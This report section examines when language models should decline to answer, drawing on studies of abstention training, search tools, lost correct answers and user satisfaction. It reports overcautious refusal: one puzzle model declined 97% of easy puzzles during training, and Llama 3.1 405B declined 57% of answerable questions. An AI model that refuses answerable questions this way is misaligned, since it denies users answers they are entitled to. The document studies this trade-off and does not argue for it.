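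*KARL* reports that a model trained with fixed rewards may never recover once it starts declining too many questions. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this happen temporarily in one of their puzzle models, which declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, then returned to about 10%.

Granite had the opposite problem when Jha and colleagues trained it on mathematics. It almost never said "I don't know" to begin with, so the training had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model got 66% of questions right, got 34% wrong and declined none. In another attempt, they taught the model to abstain before this training, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. That version got 35% right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. Per 100 questions, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than the version that never abstained.

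### Giving the model sources

Search can reduce errors without reducing the number of correct answers, because it supplies facts that the model lacks. *EMBL AI Librarian* shows this for GPT-5.4 on 91 questions about findings in biology papers. The model answered from memory, with an ordinary web search, or with EMBL's own literature-search tool.

| | Coverage | Precision | Abstention rate when not correct |
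|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 26% |
| Literature-search tool | 95.6% | 82.6% | 21% |

Web search reduced wrong answers from 75 to about 20. Of the 55 errors it removed, about 48 became correct answers and only 7 became abstentions. The search setup also instructed the model to rely only on the evidence it found and to abstain if that was insufficient, so the abstentions may be due as much to the instruction as to the search.

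Search does not always make a model abstain more often. On the four laboratory tasks from LAB-Bench, the literature-search tool had opposite effects on two models. GPT-4o declined more questions with it, and its wrong answers fell from 35 to about 30 per 100. GPT-5.4 answered about seven more questions per 100, roughly four correctly and three incorrectly. Among the questions it did not answer correctly, the share it declined fell from 28% to 16%. The results with the tool come from a public subset of about 80% of the questions, so small differences are uncertain. Still, a retrieved passage may lead a model to answer without enough evidence.

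### The price in correct answers

Abstaining loses a correct answer when the model would have been right. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured how often this happens when a model is prompted to list the facts it needs, rate its confidence in each, and answer only if the average is at least 0.9. Across 11 models and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, but about 69% of the abstentions were on questions the model got right when it had to answer. Per 100 questions, the models avoided about four wrong answers and lost about eight correct ones.

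On 300 harder questions, which five of the models answered in their own words, the same method sacrificed far fewer correct answers, about three per 100. Wrong answers fell from 41% to 27%.

The difference depends partly on how accurate the models were. If a model with accuracy a declines questions at random, it loses a/(1 − a) correct answers for each error it avoids. This ratio is 6.6 at 87% accuracy and 1.4 at 59%. The next table compares it with the number of correct answers that several methods actually lost per error avoided.

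| Method | Model and test | Correct answers lost per error avoided | If it declined at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers compared | GPT-5, SimpleQA | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| I-CALM | GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Deduction of 1 in training | Qwen, mathematics | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Deduction of 10 in training | Qwen, mathematics | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Credit of 0.3 in training | Qwen, medical exam | 1.0 | 2.4 |
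| Listing and rating facts | 11 models, misconceptions | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Listing and rating facts | Five models, harder questions | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The figures are approximate, and training may have changed what the models knew as well as when they answered. Even so, every method did better than declining at random. A method is worth using if the wrong answers it prevents would do more harm than the correct answers it loses would do good. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, all of these methods are worth using. Probably none of them is worth using for someone trying to remember a film title, because a wrong answer would do little harm.

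*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but declined 57% of the questions that could be answered.

A developer could have the model give a hedged answer instead of declining. This loses no correct answers, but people often rely on hedged answers that are wrong.

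### Do users prefer a model that always answers?

Companies may worry that customers will leave a model that often says "I don't know". Nahar and colleagues tested this with 599 Americans, split into five groups, who each rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and some were false. In four of the groups, two or four of the 18 replies said only that the AI was unable to answer, sometimes with a reason.

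On a five-point scale, participants' satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.2 for unexplained refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones but still preferred them to no answer. When there were two refusals, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them to 1.9. With four, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

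The AI's refusals also didn't make participants think its other answers were more accurate. They were right, because the researchers gave every group equal numbers of correct and false answers. An AI that declined the questions it was likely to get wrong would give more reliable answers to the rest, and people who used it for months might notice. The participants also had nothing at stake and never learned which answers were false.

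Votes on real conversations show a weaker preference in the same direction. On the website Chatbot Arena, users choose the better of two replies. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely these choices matched various traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. If the two replies always differed in these traits, users would have chosen the more confident reply 55% of the time and the one that admitted more uncertainty 47.5% of the time. The less certain replies may also have been worse in other ways.

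People respond differently when they imagine discovering an error. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was. They could accept a correct answer given with low confidence but strongly objected to a wrong one given with high confidence. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." A company's commercial incentive to have its model always answer therefore depends partly on how often customers discover the model's mistakes.

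OpenAI says its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version gives only a vague ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking implies a penalty for errors but doesn't specify its size, so a model could follow it by answering whenever it is at least 10% confident or only when it is at least 90% confident. The guidelines also don't ensure that models admit doubt, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined a question on AA-Omniscience.

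Users rarely say how much certainty they need, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.
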